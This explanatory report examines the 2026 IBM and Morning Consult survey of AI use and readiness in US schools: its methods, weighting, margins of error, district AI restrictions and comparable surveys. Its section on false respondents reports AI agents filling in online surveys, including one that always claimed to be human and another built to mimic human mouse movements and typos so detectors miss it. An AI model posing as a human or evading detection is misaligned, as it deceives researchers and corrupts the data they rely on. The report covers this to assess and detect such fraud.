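# The 2026 IBM and Morning Consult survey of AI readiness in US schools

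## What is the survey, and why did IBM commission it?

Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026) is a survey about artificial intelligence in education. In July 2026, Morning Consult, a US company that runs online polls for businesses and news organisations, interviewed 2,048 American adults, of whom 1,019 work in schools and 1,029 are parents of schoolchildren. The technology company IBM paid for the survey and published the results on 2 September 2026, with a headline claiming that AI adoption is outpacing the readiness of K-12 schools (IBM, 2026).

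K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18. Morning Consult divided those years into elementary school (kindergarten to grade 5), middle school (grades 6 to 8) and high school (grades 9 to 12). It used "educators" for everyone in the sample who works in a school or school district. That group includes 626 classroom teachers, as well as principals, district leaders, curriculum specialists and other professionals who do not teach classes. Many of the results for educators therefore cover more than just teachers.

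Morning Consult asked how familiar people are with AI, how often classes use it, what training educators have had, what worries people about it, when children should start to learn about it and who should set the rules. IBM supports its headline by comparing some of these answers. In middle schools, 76% of classroom teachers said their classes use AI at least weekly, as did 73% in high schools, but only 20% of educators said they had received extensive training.

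### AI literacy and AI readiness

The survey relies heavily on two terms that Morning Consult did not explain. One of them, AI literacy, usually means knowing what AI is, how to use it and how to judge what it produces. School systems differ on the details. New York City requires all its high school students to take two 45-minute AI literacy lessons. According to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, from New York City Public Schools, the lessons cover how AI works, data privacy and bias, and the appropriate uses of AI in school. That syllabus emphasises caution and judgement, with little practice in using the tools. A district preparing students for office work might well emphasise practice instead.

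Morning Consult asked whether AI literacy should be a required subject, an elective or neither, but the published wording does not include a description of what the subject would cover. A teacher might have pictured lessons on spotting fake images while a parent pictured lessons on writing chatbot prompts, so their answers would be about different subjects.

"Readiness" is even vaguer. The report uses the word in its title but never defines it. In the release, IBM's chief impact officer, Justina Nixon-Saintil, came closest to a definition when she said that AI readiness "means helping educators use AI thoughtfully and responsibly" so that they can build students' skills and judgement. That describes something a company or a district might do, so it gives no way to tell a ready school from an unready one.

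What the survey offers instead is a collection of separate measures:

| Subject of the question | Who answered |
|---|---|
| How ready students are to do six things, such as using AI tools responsibly | Educators and parents |
| How well the US education system is adapting to AI | Educators and parents |
| How prepared respondents feel to support AI literacy in their job, or their own child's learning about AI | Educators and parents, in separate versions |
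| How confident they are that they can support students' AI literacy | Educators |
| The most extensive AI training they have had | Educators |
| Whether their job expects them to develop AI skills | Educators |
| The biggest barriers to supporting AI literacy | Educators |
| How well equipped their child's school is to teach about AI | Parents |
| How much they know about the guidance on AI that their child receives | Parents |

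The word "ready" appears only in the question about students. All nine measures rely on what people think or remember, since Morning Consult did not test anyone's knowledge or inspect any school's rules. Educators can also look ready or unready depending on the measure, since 83% feel at least somewhat prepared to support AI literacy but only 20% have had extensive training.

The meaning of "gap" also varies across the published material. IBM used the word to mean that schools' preparations for managing AI lag behind its spread in classrooms. In its slides, Morning Consult used "readiness gap" to mean that 50% of educators think students understand what AI is, compared with 30% of parents. It also wrote of a "preparedness gap", meaning that educators feel better equipped to teach about AI than parents believe they are. Both of Morning Consult's gaps are disagreements between educators and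 parents, which could exist whether a school system was handling AI well or badly.

### IBM's fellowship

IBM gave no reason in the release for commissioning the survey, but it used the results in the same announcement to launch the IBM K-12 AI leaders fellowship, a training programme that it presented as a way "to help address that need". The first group will be up to 100 superintendents (the chief executives of school districts), other education leaders and educators from the greater New York area. They will take courses and earn credentials through SkillsBuild, IBM's free online education programme, and, with help from expert facilitators, complete a final project on putting responsible AI into practice. IBM plans to extend the fellowship to more states within its first year and to reach hundreds of education leaders.

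It is unclear whether the fellowship has begun. IBM promised it would start "this fall" but gave no date. When the broadcaster Dave Graveline published an interview with Lydia Logan, IBM's vice president for education and workforce development, on 10 October, he still described the company as launching the programme (Graveline, 2026, *Responsible Ai Adoption With IBM*). IBM does not appear to have announced since then that the first fellows have started, or who they are.

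Educators named a lack of training more often than any other barrier, at 42%, and IBM's fellowship offers training. IBM chose the survey questions and also had this programme to announce, and the results made the programme look timely. This is not evidence that IBM or Morning Consult shaped the answers, and other surveys can check the finding.

IBM sells AI software and services, so it stands to gain from school programmes. Superintendents have a large say in what technology their districts buy, and a hundred of them and their colleagues would come to know IBM's courses, credentials and staff. The company's other giving in education also involves its own products. In November, IBM (2026) named four organisations that will join the education and workforce group of its Impact Accelerator, a free programme for non-profit and government bodies whose grants consist of IBM technology and expertise.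 An organisation that builds a service with such a grant may keep using the technology afterwards. In announcing the two programmes, IBM did not report how often this happens or whether SkillsBuild has ever led to a sale. Students can also benefit from courses that serve IBM's commercial interests.

New York City's schools and their staff may not accept gifts from vendors, including free software or services that would normally cost money. The rule may not apply to SkillsBuild, which is normally free, but a fellowship with facilitators and a curriculum is harder to classify. The suburban districts that "greater New York" presumably includes would not face this question in the same form.

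### The New York and Los Angeles restrictions

IBM announced the survey, which describes AI as routine in classrooms, on the same Wednesday that the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI. The timing seems to have been a coincidence.

In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on "student-facing" generative AI, meaning software that students themselves use to produce text, images or other content. It covers the 2026-27 school year and applies to children from the city's classes for two-year-olds through grade 8. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools can apply to join one of five pilots, open to 50,000 students at most, in which a trained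 educator supervises all use. One pilot limits students to 15 minutes a week with a reading and writing tool. The city made exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities, for multilingual learners and for career programmes such as computer science.

Teachers in New York may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and handle routine tasks, but not to grade work or make decisions about students. The moratorium therefore does not prevent IBM's fellowship, which is for adults.

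The policy had changed quickly. Taitt's *No AI until high school* reported that the city's guidance of March 2026 had set no limits by grade, and that officials told principals in July to stop buying software until the new policy was ready. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that officials were switching off AI features in 38 programs already in use in the city's schools, but admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI those schools were using. A poll of about a thousand educators across the country cannot describe any one city, though it can seem to fill that gap.

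The Los Angeles restriction covers every grade, with an estimated 378,000 students, but it works through a web filter on the district's laptops and tablets. Students can still use chatbots on personal phones or computers, unless they have signed in there with a district account. Staff disclosed the block at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI. LAist reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board* that it surprised both parents and board members. Previously, the district told K-12 Dive, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools once they had taken a course in digital citizenship and read the district's rules on responsible use.

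Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York soon afterwards. According to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, New York's chancellor at the time was ready to "embrace" the chatbot by May 2023, and the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules that August. The same article described the new policies as more restrictive than those of most other districts. The policies affect just under a million of the country's roughly 50 million public school students. They are a poor guide to what the average American school was doing in September 2026. They also could not have influenced the survey answers, because Morning Consult finished its interviews in July.

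Neither district had relaxed its rule by the end of November. The pressure to do so came from Google, whose Chromebook laptops and classroom software are widely used in American schools. In early November, Google announced that schools that turn off its AI will also lose its search engine from early 2027, because it considers the two too closely integrated to separate. Mamdani replied that Google was using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*). Google said it was giving schools more control, because search and its Gemini AI services would be off by default and each school could choose which to turn on.

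The dispute also revealed a gap in New York's moratorium. The city had disabled Google's chatbot and conversational search mode on students' Chromebooks, but AI-written summaries still appeared at the top of ordinary search results, and the city had to ask Google to remove them. *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing Google's terms. By 27 November the district was blocking Google's AI features, and *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) found school districts considering whether to drop Google's products altogether.

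Both cities have left the longer-term decision until 2027. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others is due to give New York its recommendations in April. The Los Angeles committee has meetings scheduled until April and will advise the school board by the end of the school year.

### Federal and state rules

The federal government has mostly left these choices to school districts. In August 2026 the US Department of Education wrote to schools about limits on screens and classroom technology. It warned them not to confuse educational software with consumer technology, but called limits on devices a local decision. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that specialists in education technology told senators in June that districts lack the federal resources they need to introduce AI well.

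Federal duties that affect AI in schools come largely from older privacy and safety laws. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives families the right to see and protect a child's education records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers personal information that online services collect from children under 13, and the Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to shield students from harmful material online. A school that adopts an AI tutor has to consider all three, but none requires it to train teachers or teach AI literacy. PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds* reported that Congress was expected to take up bills on children's safe use of AI that would also formalise AI literacy for students.

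States have added their own rules. Some protect student data, some require schools to notify parents of certain uses of AI, and some let parents opt out. Under New York State's Education Law 2-d, for example, every vendor must sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, explain what it collects and meet recognised security standards. New York City Public Schools checks software against these requirements before any school may use it with children. The review does not yet cover bias in the software or whether it helps students learn.

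## How was the survey carried out, and how precise are its figures?

Morning Consult interviewed respondents online in two groups that do not overlap, educators and parents. Educators qualified through their jobs, and parents qualified if they had a child in grades K-12 and made decisions about that child, alone or jointly.

Many people are both parents and educators. Morning Consult put each of them in only one group so that nobody was counted twice, but did not say how it chose the group. If most teachers with school-age children went into the educator group, the parent group is missing most of the parents who teach, and the difference between the groups will look slightly larger than it is. This effect is probably small, because few parents work in schools. Putting these teachers in the parent group instead would distort the comparison more, because the educator group would then include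 far fewer parents than a real school staff does.

Questioning both parents and educators in one project is still an unusual strength of the design. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of research on attitudes to AI in schools, listed 360 studies when it was last checked on 17 August, about two weeks before IBM published. Only 67 covered parents, fewer than for any other group, and only 30 measured parents and teachers together. When two pollsters question parents and teachers separately, a difference in the answers may come from the wording or timing. Here both groups answered many identical questions in the same month. For example, 28% of parents and 12% of educators said that AI does not belong in K-12 education at this time. That 16-point gap is likely to be more reliable than either percentage, provided that the recruitment method distorted both groups in much the same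 way.

### What the report leaves out

Morning Consult described its methodology on one slide, which lists the size of each group, the month of the survey, the online format and the margins of error. The company's only information about weighting is that the results use "the study weight variable (wts)", which is the name of a column in a data file. Readers cannot tell whether it adjusted for age, sex, region, grade level or anything else.

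The slide also doesn't state where the respondents came from, what they received for taking part, or how the company checked that they worked in schools. Its only date is "July 2026", when most American schools are on holiday and teachers would have been answering from memory. The wording of the questions appears in small print under the charts, but the slide doesn't include the full questionnaire, with its screening questions and question order, or the "banner tables" it mentions, which would break down every answer by group.

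The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for US pollsters, has a template for required disclosures that asks for the dates of data collection and the sample size from each list or panel used. The IBM report does not fully meet that standard.

Morning Consult has published more detail about its methods when working for another client. In April 2026 it surveyed 1,031 teachers for EdChoice, a non-profit that promotes school choice. EdChoice's *Teachers and K–12 Education* (2026) gives the dates (1 to 9 April), the median interview length (11.8 minutes) and the participation rate (51%), and describes the sample as non-probability. Morning Consult set quotas for age and years of teaching experience, and weighted the answers by age, race, ethnicity, gender and experience.

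This is the best available guide to how Morning Consult samples teachers, though the company may have used a different method for IBM. The IBM sample also includes principals, district leaders and specialists, for whom a quota on years of teaching would make less sense.

### How people get into the sample

Morning Consult says in its general description of its methods that its software connects to a worldwide network of survey panel providers, which together reach tens of millions of adults. Algorithms bid for respondents to limit the cost and time of collecting responses. The company then fills quotas, which are target numbers of people by age and other characteristics, and weights the results.

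Panels of this kind are usually opt-in, meaning that their members signed up to answer online surveys, generally for a reward. According to Gallup, panel companies find members through online advertisements, professional membership lists and consumer lists such as those of airline loyalty schemes. Opt-in panels are quick and cheap, and they can reach small populations, such as school employees, that would take a long time to find by telephone.

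The drawback is that nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included in the sample. In a probability sample, the pollster draws names at random from a list that covers the population, such as a register of addresses or of school staff, so every member has a known chance of selection. Many people may still refuse to take part, but the pollster knows whom the sample was meant to represent. A few organisations maintain standing samples of school staff for research. RAND's *American Educator Panels*, for instance, include more than 25,000 teachers and 8,000 principals, and RAND describes them as nationally representative.

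The difference could matter a good deal in a survey about AI. Teachers who answer online surveys in their spare time may well be more comfortable with new software than their colleagues. If so, the sample will overstate how many teachers use AI, and weighting will not necessarily correct it. For example, if women in their forties are underrepresented, the pollster can count each of them more heavily to give the group its correct share, but they are still women who joined an online panel. Neither IBM nor Morning Consult has published a check on whether the sample overstates AI use in this way.

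Morning Consult blends respondents from several panels, partly to reduce the effect of any one panel's peculiarities. The company acknowledged in *Collecting Unique, High-Quality Respondents in Today's Online Sample Marketplace* that the same person may belong to more than one panel. It identifies repeat respondents by a digital "fingerprint".

### False respondents

Some people who take online surveys, known to pollsters as bogus respondents, make little or no effort to answer truthfully. According to Pew Research Center (2026), they mainly threaten opt-in polls, while polls that recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune. According to slides from a National Academies meeting (2024), bogus respondents are concentrated in certain demographic groups, so they can distort a subgroup's results much more than the overall total.

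Surveys of a particular occupation are especially vulnerable to people who lie about their jobs. Consider a hypothetical panel of 1,000 adults, 30 of whom work in schools. If 1% of the other 970 claimed to work in a school to qualify for a paid survey, there would be about ten impostors alongside the 30 real educators, or a quarter of the sample. The screening questions therefore matter, and unfortunately Morning Consult did not publish them.

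Morning Consult asks professional groups what it calls shibboleth questions, which real members of the profession can answer easily and most other people cannot. Physicians, for example, might get a question about a diagnosis. *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* (Martherus, 2025) describes this practice along with the company's other defences, which include attention checks and checks on a respondent's internet address and location. The IBM report does not mention whether educators had to pass any such test.

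Martherus focused mostly on a newer problem, people who let an AI agent fill in the survey for them. He had Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, complete a test survey 100 times. It passed every attention check and, when asked, always claimed to be human. But it could be detected because it pasted its longer answers instead of typing them, and 96% of the time it named plain vanilla or chocolate as its favourite ice cream. Martherus found similar traces in about 0.01% of Morning Consult's own interviews from one month, and the existing checks had already removed more than 90% of those.

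That estimate predates the IBM survey by about a year and covers one agent that was easy to recognise. Later agents are harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an agent built by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, that imitates a person's mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detection methods on surveys that AI had completed in several ways. When an agent had filled in the whole survey while posing as an invented person, standard detectors did little better than guessing. The paper's own method, which looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

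Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), gave detection tests to respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

Andrew Gordon, of the survey company Prolific, and colleagues found much less cause for concern in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected AI agents in 1% or less of cases on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 11% to 16%. Even there, the answers looked more like those of older scripted bots than AI agents. However, Prolific paid for the study and sells access to respondents. Westwood also objects that outsiders cannot verify the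 result because Prolific has not released its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

Gordon's study found that the quality of answers from real people varied greatly with the type of supplier, and that this mattered several times more than AI did. Panels that recruit their own members did best, and marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources did worst. Morning Consult's system of bidding across a network of providers sounds closer to a marketplace, although its own checks may remove many of the poor answers.

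None of these studies can show how many answers in the IBM survey were false. But the psychologist Leib Litman has traced many suspicious survey accounts to real people abroad who take surveys for money. He found that they say yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes tends to qualify them for more work. If a few such people were among the educators surveyed, they would tend to raise the percentages for using AI, knowing about it and feeling prepared for it.

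### The margins of error

A margin of error describes how far a result would usually stray from the true figure if a pollster drew many random samples of the same size. For a simple random sample the formula is:

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered the question. The figure 1.96 sets the level of confidence, so that about 95 samples in 100 would land within the margin. The expression p(1−p) is largest when p is 0.5, so pollsters normally quote the margin for a result of 50%. For the 1,019 educators that gives:

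1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,019) = 0.031, or about ±3 points

Since n is under a square root, a group one quarter as large has twice the margin. Morning Consult's published margins match this formula when applied to the raw number of respondents in each group. The company did not publish margins for two groups of teachers, so the table adds them.

| Group | Respondents | Published margin | Margin by the formula |
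|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1,029 | ±3 | ±3.1 |
| Educators | 1,019 | ±3 | ±3.1 |
| Classroom teachers | 626 | ±4 | ±3.9 |
| Middle school educators | 357 | ±5 | ±5.2 |
| Elementary school educators | 351 | ±5 | ±5.2 |
| High school educators | 261 | ±6 | ±6.1 |
| Middle school teachers | 218 | none | ±6.6 |
| High school teachers | 125 | none | ±8.8 |

The two missing margins are for the survey's best-known figures, the 76% of middle school teachers and 73% of high school teachers who reported weekly use of AI in their classrooms. Margins shrink a little as a result moves away from 50%. The formula gives ±5.7 points for the 76%, a range of about 70% to 82%, and ±7.8 points for the 73%, a range of about 65% to 81%.

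The margin-of-error formula strictly applies only to probability samples, because it measures the error that comes from random sampling, and Morning Consult appears not to have drawn a random sample. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) ties the margin of sampling error to probability polls, and the pollster Langer (2026) quoted the association's view that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Some online pollsters publish a "credibility interval" instead, but AAPOR (2023) warns that it depends on assumptions that may be hard to validate.

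The polling profession has not been entirely consistent about how to state the precision of a non-probability survey. Non-binding guidance from AAPOR (2016) listed the simple random sample formula, which Morning Consult used, among four common ways to do so. In its work for EdChoice, the company labelled the same calculation more carefully, calling it a "measure of precision".

aiEDU's catalogue is stricter. It accepts opt-in surveys as evidence of "direction and pattern" but not as the source of a reliable margin of error, and it criticises another education company for quoting ±3 points on a sample of its own customers. A reasonable compromise is to treat the margins in the table as a minimum. They allow only for chance, so the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

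### What the weighting did

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In an example from Morning Consult (2024), half of a sample is under 45, but the census shows that only 46% of the population is. The pollster counts each younger person as 0.92 of a person and each older one as 1.08. The company says it may have to use population figures from academic or industry sources for niche audiences that official statistics do not cover. It has not said which source it used for educators.

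The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the weighting did to the balance between grade levels. Of the 626 classroom teachers, 218 teach in middle schools and 125 in high schools. That leaves at most 283 elementary teachers, or 45% of the total. Weekly use of AI was 45% among elementary teachers and, averaged across the middle and high school teachers, about 75%. For all classroom teachers it was 58%. If e is the share of elementary teachers after weighting, then:

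45e + 75(1 − e) = 58

Elementary teachers seem to make up about 57% of the weighted sample, compared with at most 45% of the people who answered. The 57% figure is an estimate, not a published number, and rounding in the percentages it is based on could move it by three or four points either way. Without weighting, the overall figure for weekly use would have been about 61%.

Answers to a question put to all educators give similar evidence. In elementary schools, 23% of educators called themselves very familiar with AI, compared with 51% in middle schools, 44% in high schools and 37% overall. The overall figure is consistent with the others if elementary educators carry about 44% of the weight, although they are only 36% of the respondents with a stated grade level.

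An adjustment in this direction seems sensible. The raw sample leans heavily towards middle schools, which account for 35% of its classroom teachers but only three of the thirteen grades. Morning Consult may have weighted directly by grade level. The shift could also be a by-product of weighting by sex, because elementary teachers are more often women.

Weighting makes results less precise. Pollsters express the loss as a "design effect", the factor by which weighting increases the variance of a result, and the margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. AAPOR notes that most high-quality surveys include design effects in the margins they report. Morning Consult's margins for the IBM survey match the basic formula, which doesn't account for weighting, so they don't include a design effect.

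The shift between grade levels would by itself widen each margin of error by only perhaps 2%. Adjustments for age, race or region could add more. Morning Consult reported a design effect of 1.38 for a 2024 election poll in Pennsylvania. The same design effect here would widen the margin from ±3.1 to ±3.6 points for all educators, and from ±8.8 to ±10.3 points for high school teachers.

### Which differences are larger than chance

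To compare two groups one has to combine the uncertainty of both. The margin for a difference is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error for the difference in weekly AI use between middle and high schools is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/218 + 0.73 × 0.27/125), or ±9.6 points. The measured difference is only 3 points (76% in middle schools and 73% in high schools), so chance could easily have produced it. The survey gives no reason to think that middle school classes use AI more often than high school classes.

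The 31-point gap with elementary schools (76% versus 45%) is much larger than the margin of error. Morning Consult did not report how many elementary teachers answered, but if there were 283, the margin for the difference would be ±8.1 points. The true number may be lower, because some educators in the sample fall outside the three levels, but even with only 100 elementary teachers the margin would be about ±11 points.

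The next table applies the same test to some other comparisons that IBM or Morning Consult made, or that readers might make from the charts. The last column uses the Pennsylvania design effect as a guess at how much weighting reduces precision.

| Comparison | Difference | Margin for the difference | With a design effect of 1.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly AI use: middle (76%) and elementary teachers (45%) | 31 | ±8.1 | ±9.5 |
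| Weekly AI use: middle (76%) and high school teachers (73%) | 3 | ±9.6 | ±11.3 |
| Daily AI use: high (45%) and middle school teachers (36%) | 9 | ±10.8 | ±12.7 |
| Extensive AI training: high (29%) and middle school educators (26%) | 3 | ±7.1 | ±8.4 |
| AI skills a formal expectation of the job: middle (37%) and high school educators (26%) | 11 | ±7.3 | ±8.6 |
| Worry about cost of AI: "administrators" (22%) and classroom teachers (11%) | 11 | ±4.8 | ±5.6 |
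| Worry about teacher training: "administrators" (26%) and classroom teachers (19%) | 7 | ±5.3 | ±6.2 |

IBM highlighted that 45% of high school teachers reported using AI daily or almost daily, 9 points above the figure for middle schools. But the survey included only 125 high school teachers, so the gap could be due to chance.

Morning Consult also overstates small differences in some of its slide headings. According to one, parents of high school students are more comfortable than other parents with their children using AI for nearly every task, particularly personalised learning, at 44%. The figure was 42% for parents of middle school students and 41% for all parents. Differences of two or three points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

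### The "administrators" and other unclear bases

Morning Consult compared the worries of classroom teachers with those of a group it labeled "School & District Administrators", and IBM repeated the comparison in its press release. The group has 393 members, the same as the number of educators in the survey who were not classroom teachers (1,019 minus 626).

The "administrators" therefore seem to be everyone in the educator sample who does not teach a class, including specialists and other staff as well as principals and district leaders. The differences over cost and training are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are between teachers and all other school staff, so they may not describe the people who run schools. Morning Consult could evidently have separated the leaders, because elsewhere it reported that 91% of school leaders and 90% of district leaders feel at least somewhat prepared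 to support AI literacy. It did not state how many leaders it interviewed in either group.

Several other sample sizes vary between slides. The number of parents with a child in middle school is 375 on most slides and 378 on one, and the number with a child in high school changes from 519 to 514. These discrepancies are too small to affect any percentage.

The number of educators who have used AI is 975 in the chart on familiarity and 959 in the chart on how they use it. The lower number fits the report better, since 94% of the 1,019 educators surveyed, or about 958, said they had tried an AI tool at least once. Morning Consult did not explain the 16-person difference.

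Two charts show who within a school system respondents think should take the lead on AI, one for preparing students and the other for setting rules. Morning Consult gives the same base for both charts, the 457 educators and 432 parents who said school systems should be primarily responsible. The parent figure matches the 42% of parents who gave that answer about preparing students, but only 34%, or about 350 parents, gave it about setting rules. Either the second chart has a smaller base than the slide states, or it includes parents who did not say school systems should be primarily responsible for setting rules.

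The largest discrepancy is in the number of educators asked how they use AI in their teaching. Of the 959 who had used AI, 62% said they had used it for teaching or instruction, which comes to about 595 people. The follow-up question, about uses such as lesson planning and grading, has a base of 358. Weighting cannot explain a gap of more than 200. Perhaps Morning Consult put the question only to classroom teachers. If 94% of the 626 teachers had tried AI and 62% of those had taught with it, the base would be about 365, which is close. But the footnote refers to the 358 as educators in general. Until the company explains the number, it is unclear which educators are covered by the chart's 67% figure for using AI to create classroom materials.

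## How often is AI used in US classrooms?

Morning Consult asked the 626 classroom teachers in its sample, "How often, if at all, is AI currently being used in your classroom?" Daily or almost daily use was reported by 22% and use a few times a week by 36%, which add up to the report's figure of 58% for weekly use. Another 17% answered a few times a month, 12% rarely and 11% never. The remaining 2% or so were unsure.

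The company also published full answers for middle and high school teachers, but for elementary teachers it gave only the weekly total, 45%. A rough estimate of the rest is possible, because elementary teachers seem to make up about 57% of the weighted sample. Daily use averages about 39% across the middle and high school teachers. If x is the percentage of elementary teachers who reported daily use, then:

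0.57x + 0.43 × 39 = 22

This makes x about 9%. The same calculation for each of the other answers completes the elementary column below.

| Answer | All classroom teachers | Elementary (estimated) | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or almost daily | 22% | 9% | 36% | 45% |
| A few times a week | 36% | 36% | 40% | 28% |
| A few times a month | 17% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| Rarely | 12% | 17% | 6% | 4% |
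| Never | 11% | 15% | 7% | 5% |

Rounding and the uncertain weights could move the estimates by about three points, and sampling error could move them further. Even so, nearly all of the difference in weekly use between elementary and higher grades comes from daily use, which was roughly four times as common in the higher grades. Elementary teachers were about as likely as the others to report use a few times a week.

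An earlier survey by the research organisation RAND also found low use among elementary teachers. Education Week (2024) reported that 11% of them used AI tools in their work, compared with 19% of teachers of science, technology, engineering and maths and 27% of teachers of English and social studies.

The way schools organise the day may explain part of the gap. Most elementary teachers spend the day with a single class. A high school teacher may see more than a hundred students in five or six lessons, and can report daily use even if only a few of them use AI in one lesson each day. The 45% figure for high schools therefore doesn't mean 45% of high school students use AI in class every day.

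### What the question leaves open

Morning Consult asked how often AI was used in classrooms, but not who used it. A teacher whose students write with a chatbot and a teacher who makes worksheets with one at home could both answer "daily". In its chart heading, Morning Consult presented the results for middle and high schools as the share of educators who use AI every week. A reader of IBM's headline could just as easily assume that the students are the users.

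It is also unclear what teachers counted as AI. Morning Consult gave chatbots, image generators and voice assistants as examples when it asked about people's personal experience with AI, but the published wording of the classroom question has no examples. A teacher who had voice assistants in mind might count using a smart speaker to set a timer.

Other teachers may have underreported AI use. Sy Doan, a RAND researcher, told Education Week that teachers may not know that software such as Google Classroom and Khan Academy has AI features. AI can be in a classroom without anyone there choosing it, as New York City officials found when they had to switch off AI features in 38 programs.

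The survey had no answer option for classes that use AI once a week. The closest options were "a few times a week" and "a few times a month". Some teachers of these classes probably chose the monthly option, in which case the true share with at least weekly use would be a little above 58%.

The word "currently" is also ambiguous, because most teachers had no class in July. They presumably described the school year that had just ended, but they may have had different periods in mind, such as the last weeks of term or the whole year. Anyone who took the question literally would have answered "never". Only 11% gave that answer, so literal readings can't have lowered the results by much.

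### What educators use AI for

Of the 959 educators who had used AI, 62% had used it for teaching or instruction and 63% for personal purposes. Morning Consult then asked a smaller group what they had used AI for in their teaching, allowing more than one answer. It is unclear who was in this group.

| Use in teaching | Share |
|---|---|
| Creating classroom materials | 67% |
| Lesson planning | 62% |
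| Personalising instruction or assignments for individual students | 55% |
| Supporting students with diverse learning needs | 47% |
| Analysing data on student performance | 29% |
| Grading, feedback or assessment | 29% |

Teachers can do most of this work without students in the room. A teacher who reported personalising instruction might have had students use software that adapts to their answers, or might have asked a chatbot for an easier version of a text. None of the options describes students using AI themselves, so the survey doesn't show how common that is.

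RAND separated teachers' own use of AI from its use with students in a survey about the 2023-24 school year. A quarter of English, maths and science teachers had used AI for planning or teaching. According to eSchool News (2025), 64% of those users had only planned lessons with it, 11% had only introduced it to their students and 25% had done both. So about 9% of all the teachers surveyed had introduced AI to their students. The percentage is probably much higher now, but the survey shows that the share of teachers who use AI can be much larger than the share who bring it to their students.

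### What parents think is happening

Morning Consult asked parents how often, to the best of their knowledge, AI was "being used" at their child's school. It published the answers from parents of middle school and high school students. Among middle school parents, 16% said daily or almost daily and 32% said a few times a week, a total of 48%. Among high school parents, the figures were 22% and 25%, a total of 47%. Another 23% of middle school parents and 25% of high school parents were unsure.

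These totals are 28 and 26 points below what teachers reported at the same levels. Much of the difference comes from the parents who were unsure. Without them, the share of parents reporting weekly use rises to 62% for middle schools and 63% for high schools, and the gap with teachers shrinks to about 14 and 10 points.

However, teachers were answering about one classroom and parents about a whole school. If three-quarters of middle school teachers have AI in use every week, almost every middle school must have some weekly use, and nearly all well-informed parents would have said so. The gap between the two accounts is therefore wider than the difference in percentages. Either parents miss a lot of what happens at school or the teachers' figures are too high.

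Parents probably miss a lot of classroom AI use, because a worksheet that a teacher made with a chatbot looks like any other. Parents who had used AI themselves were hardly more likely to report weekly use, at 52% for middle schools and 50% for high schools, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to help parents notice it much.

Parents also underestimated AI use when Pew Research Center (2026) asked both teenagers and parents about chatbots. According to Fortune (2026), 64% of teenagers said they used them, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did and nearly three in ten were unsure. Pew's figures cover use anywhere, including at home, where parents are more likely to notice it than at school.

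### What other surveys have found

Gallup has published the most useful figures for comparison, in studies with the Walton Family Foundation, a philanthropy that funds education. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for their work that school year. The share was 66% among high school teachers and 69% among early-career teachers. Of all the teachers surveyed, 32% used AI at least weekly and 28% used it less often (Walton Family Foundation, 2025). Gallup surveyed 2,232 public school teachers between 18 March and 11 April 2025 (DevX, *Teachers report saving weeks annually using AI*).

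In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman reported that six in ten teachers use AI for work and three in ten use it weekly, but they credited both figures to "prior research". The figures therefore predate the Gallup survey they described, which was about guidance on AI use. That survey of 2,069 public school teachers ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026 and drew on a nationally representative probability panel.

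Gallup has since updated the figure for any use, reporting that 59% of K-12 educators used AI tools during the last school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). It surveyed 1,952 members of the Gallup Panel between 28 July and 14 August 2026 (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). AI tools included chatbots and adaptive learning systems, which adjust exercises to a student's answers. Use was highest among people in their forties (67%) and lowest among those aged 60 and over (46%).

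A survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024-25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Gallup's figure for the same school year was 60%. The 25-point gap can't come from a change in teachers' habits, since both surveys cover the same year, so it must come from differences in the samples or the questions.

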